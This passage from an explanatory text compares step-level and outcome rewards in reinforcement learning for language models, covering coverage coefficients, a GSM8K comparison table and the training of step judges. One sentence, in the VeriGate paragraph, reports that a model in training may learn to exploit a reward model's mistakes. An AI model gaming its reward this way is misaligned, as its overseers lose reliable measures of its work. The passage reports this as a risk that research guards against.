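A learner can also use outcome rewards to score steps without human labels. Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage, the change it makes to the expected final reward under any fixed strategy, is a valid step reward. The learner can estimate it by completing the solution many times from that step. For parity, though, the signal is still weak. With 50 bits and random later choices, the first correct choice changes the success rate by about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, so detecting the change would take around $10^{30}$ completions. *The Critical Horizon* (2026)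 states more generally that outcome data can reveal whether a step was valid only through the difference the step makes to outcomes.

### The starting model

How often a model succeeds at first depends on what it learned before reinforcement learning. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio of the ideal model's probability for a response to the starting model's probability for the same response. It is roughly the number of responses the starting model must write before a good one appears by chance. If only one 50-step solution is correct, the coefficient is 194 for a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and about $10^{15}$ for one that gets each step right half the time.

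For a simplified class of models, a learner that explores unusual responses can need far fewer reward checks than this coefficient suggests, but it still has to do the computation of generating responses. Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model must draw at least about as many as the coefficient, unless training strongly penalises departures from the starting model. Under further assumptions, exploring step by step instead of writing whole responses reduces this computation, because the model then needs good coverage only of individual steps.

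### Recent comparisons

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) directly compared the two kinds of reward by training small language models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Weight on step rewards | Weight on outcome reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |

Step rewards alone did best, about 10 percentage points above outcome rewards. But giving step rewards a weight of 0.1 produced a worse result than leaving them out, so a difference of a few points between two rows may not be meaningful. Outcome rewards alone raised accuracy by 20 points, so the final answers carried a usable signal for these problems.

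Step rewards usually come from a trained reward model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased or badly calibrated. The model being trained may also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A reliable answer check is much harder to fool, but it provides less information. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) therefore trains its step judges on both step labels and outcome labels. With the number of step labels fixed, increasing the share of outcome labels from 50 to 90 per cent raised accuracy after reinforcement learning from about 63.2 to 65.8 per cent.

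A model can learn to judge individual steps from outcome rewards alone. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) have a model read a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and then judge the final answer. The reward depends only on that last judgement. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters became good at finding faulty steps on the ProcessBench benchmark. The researchers expect the method to work when checking the steps helps the model judge the answer. But in a task like parity, finding a wrong step would show only that the answer has a 50% chance of being right.
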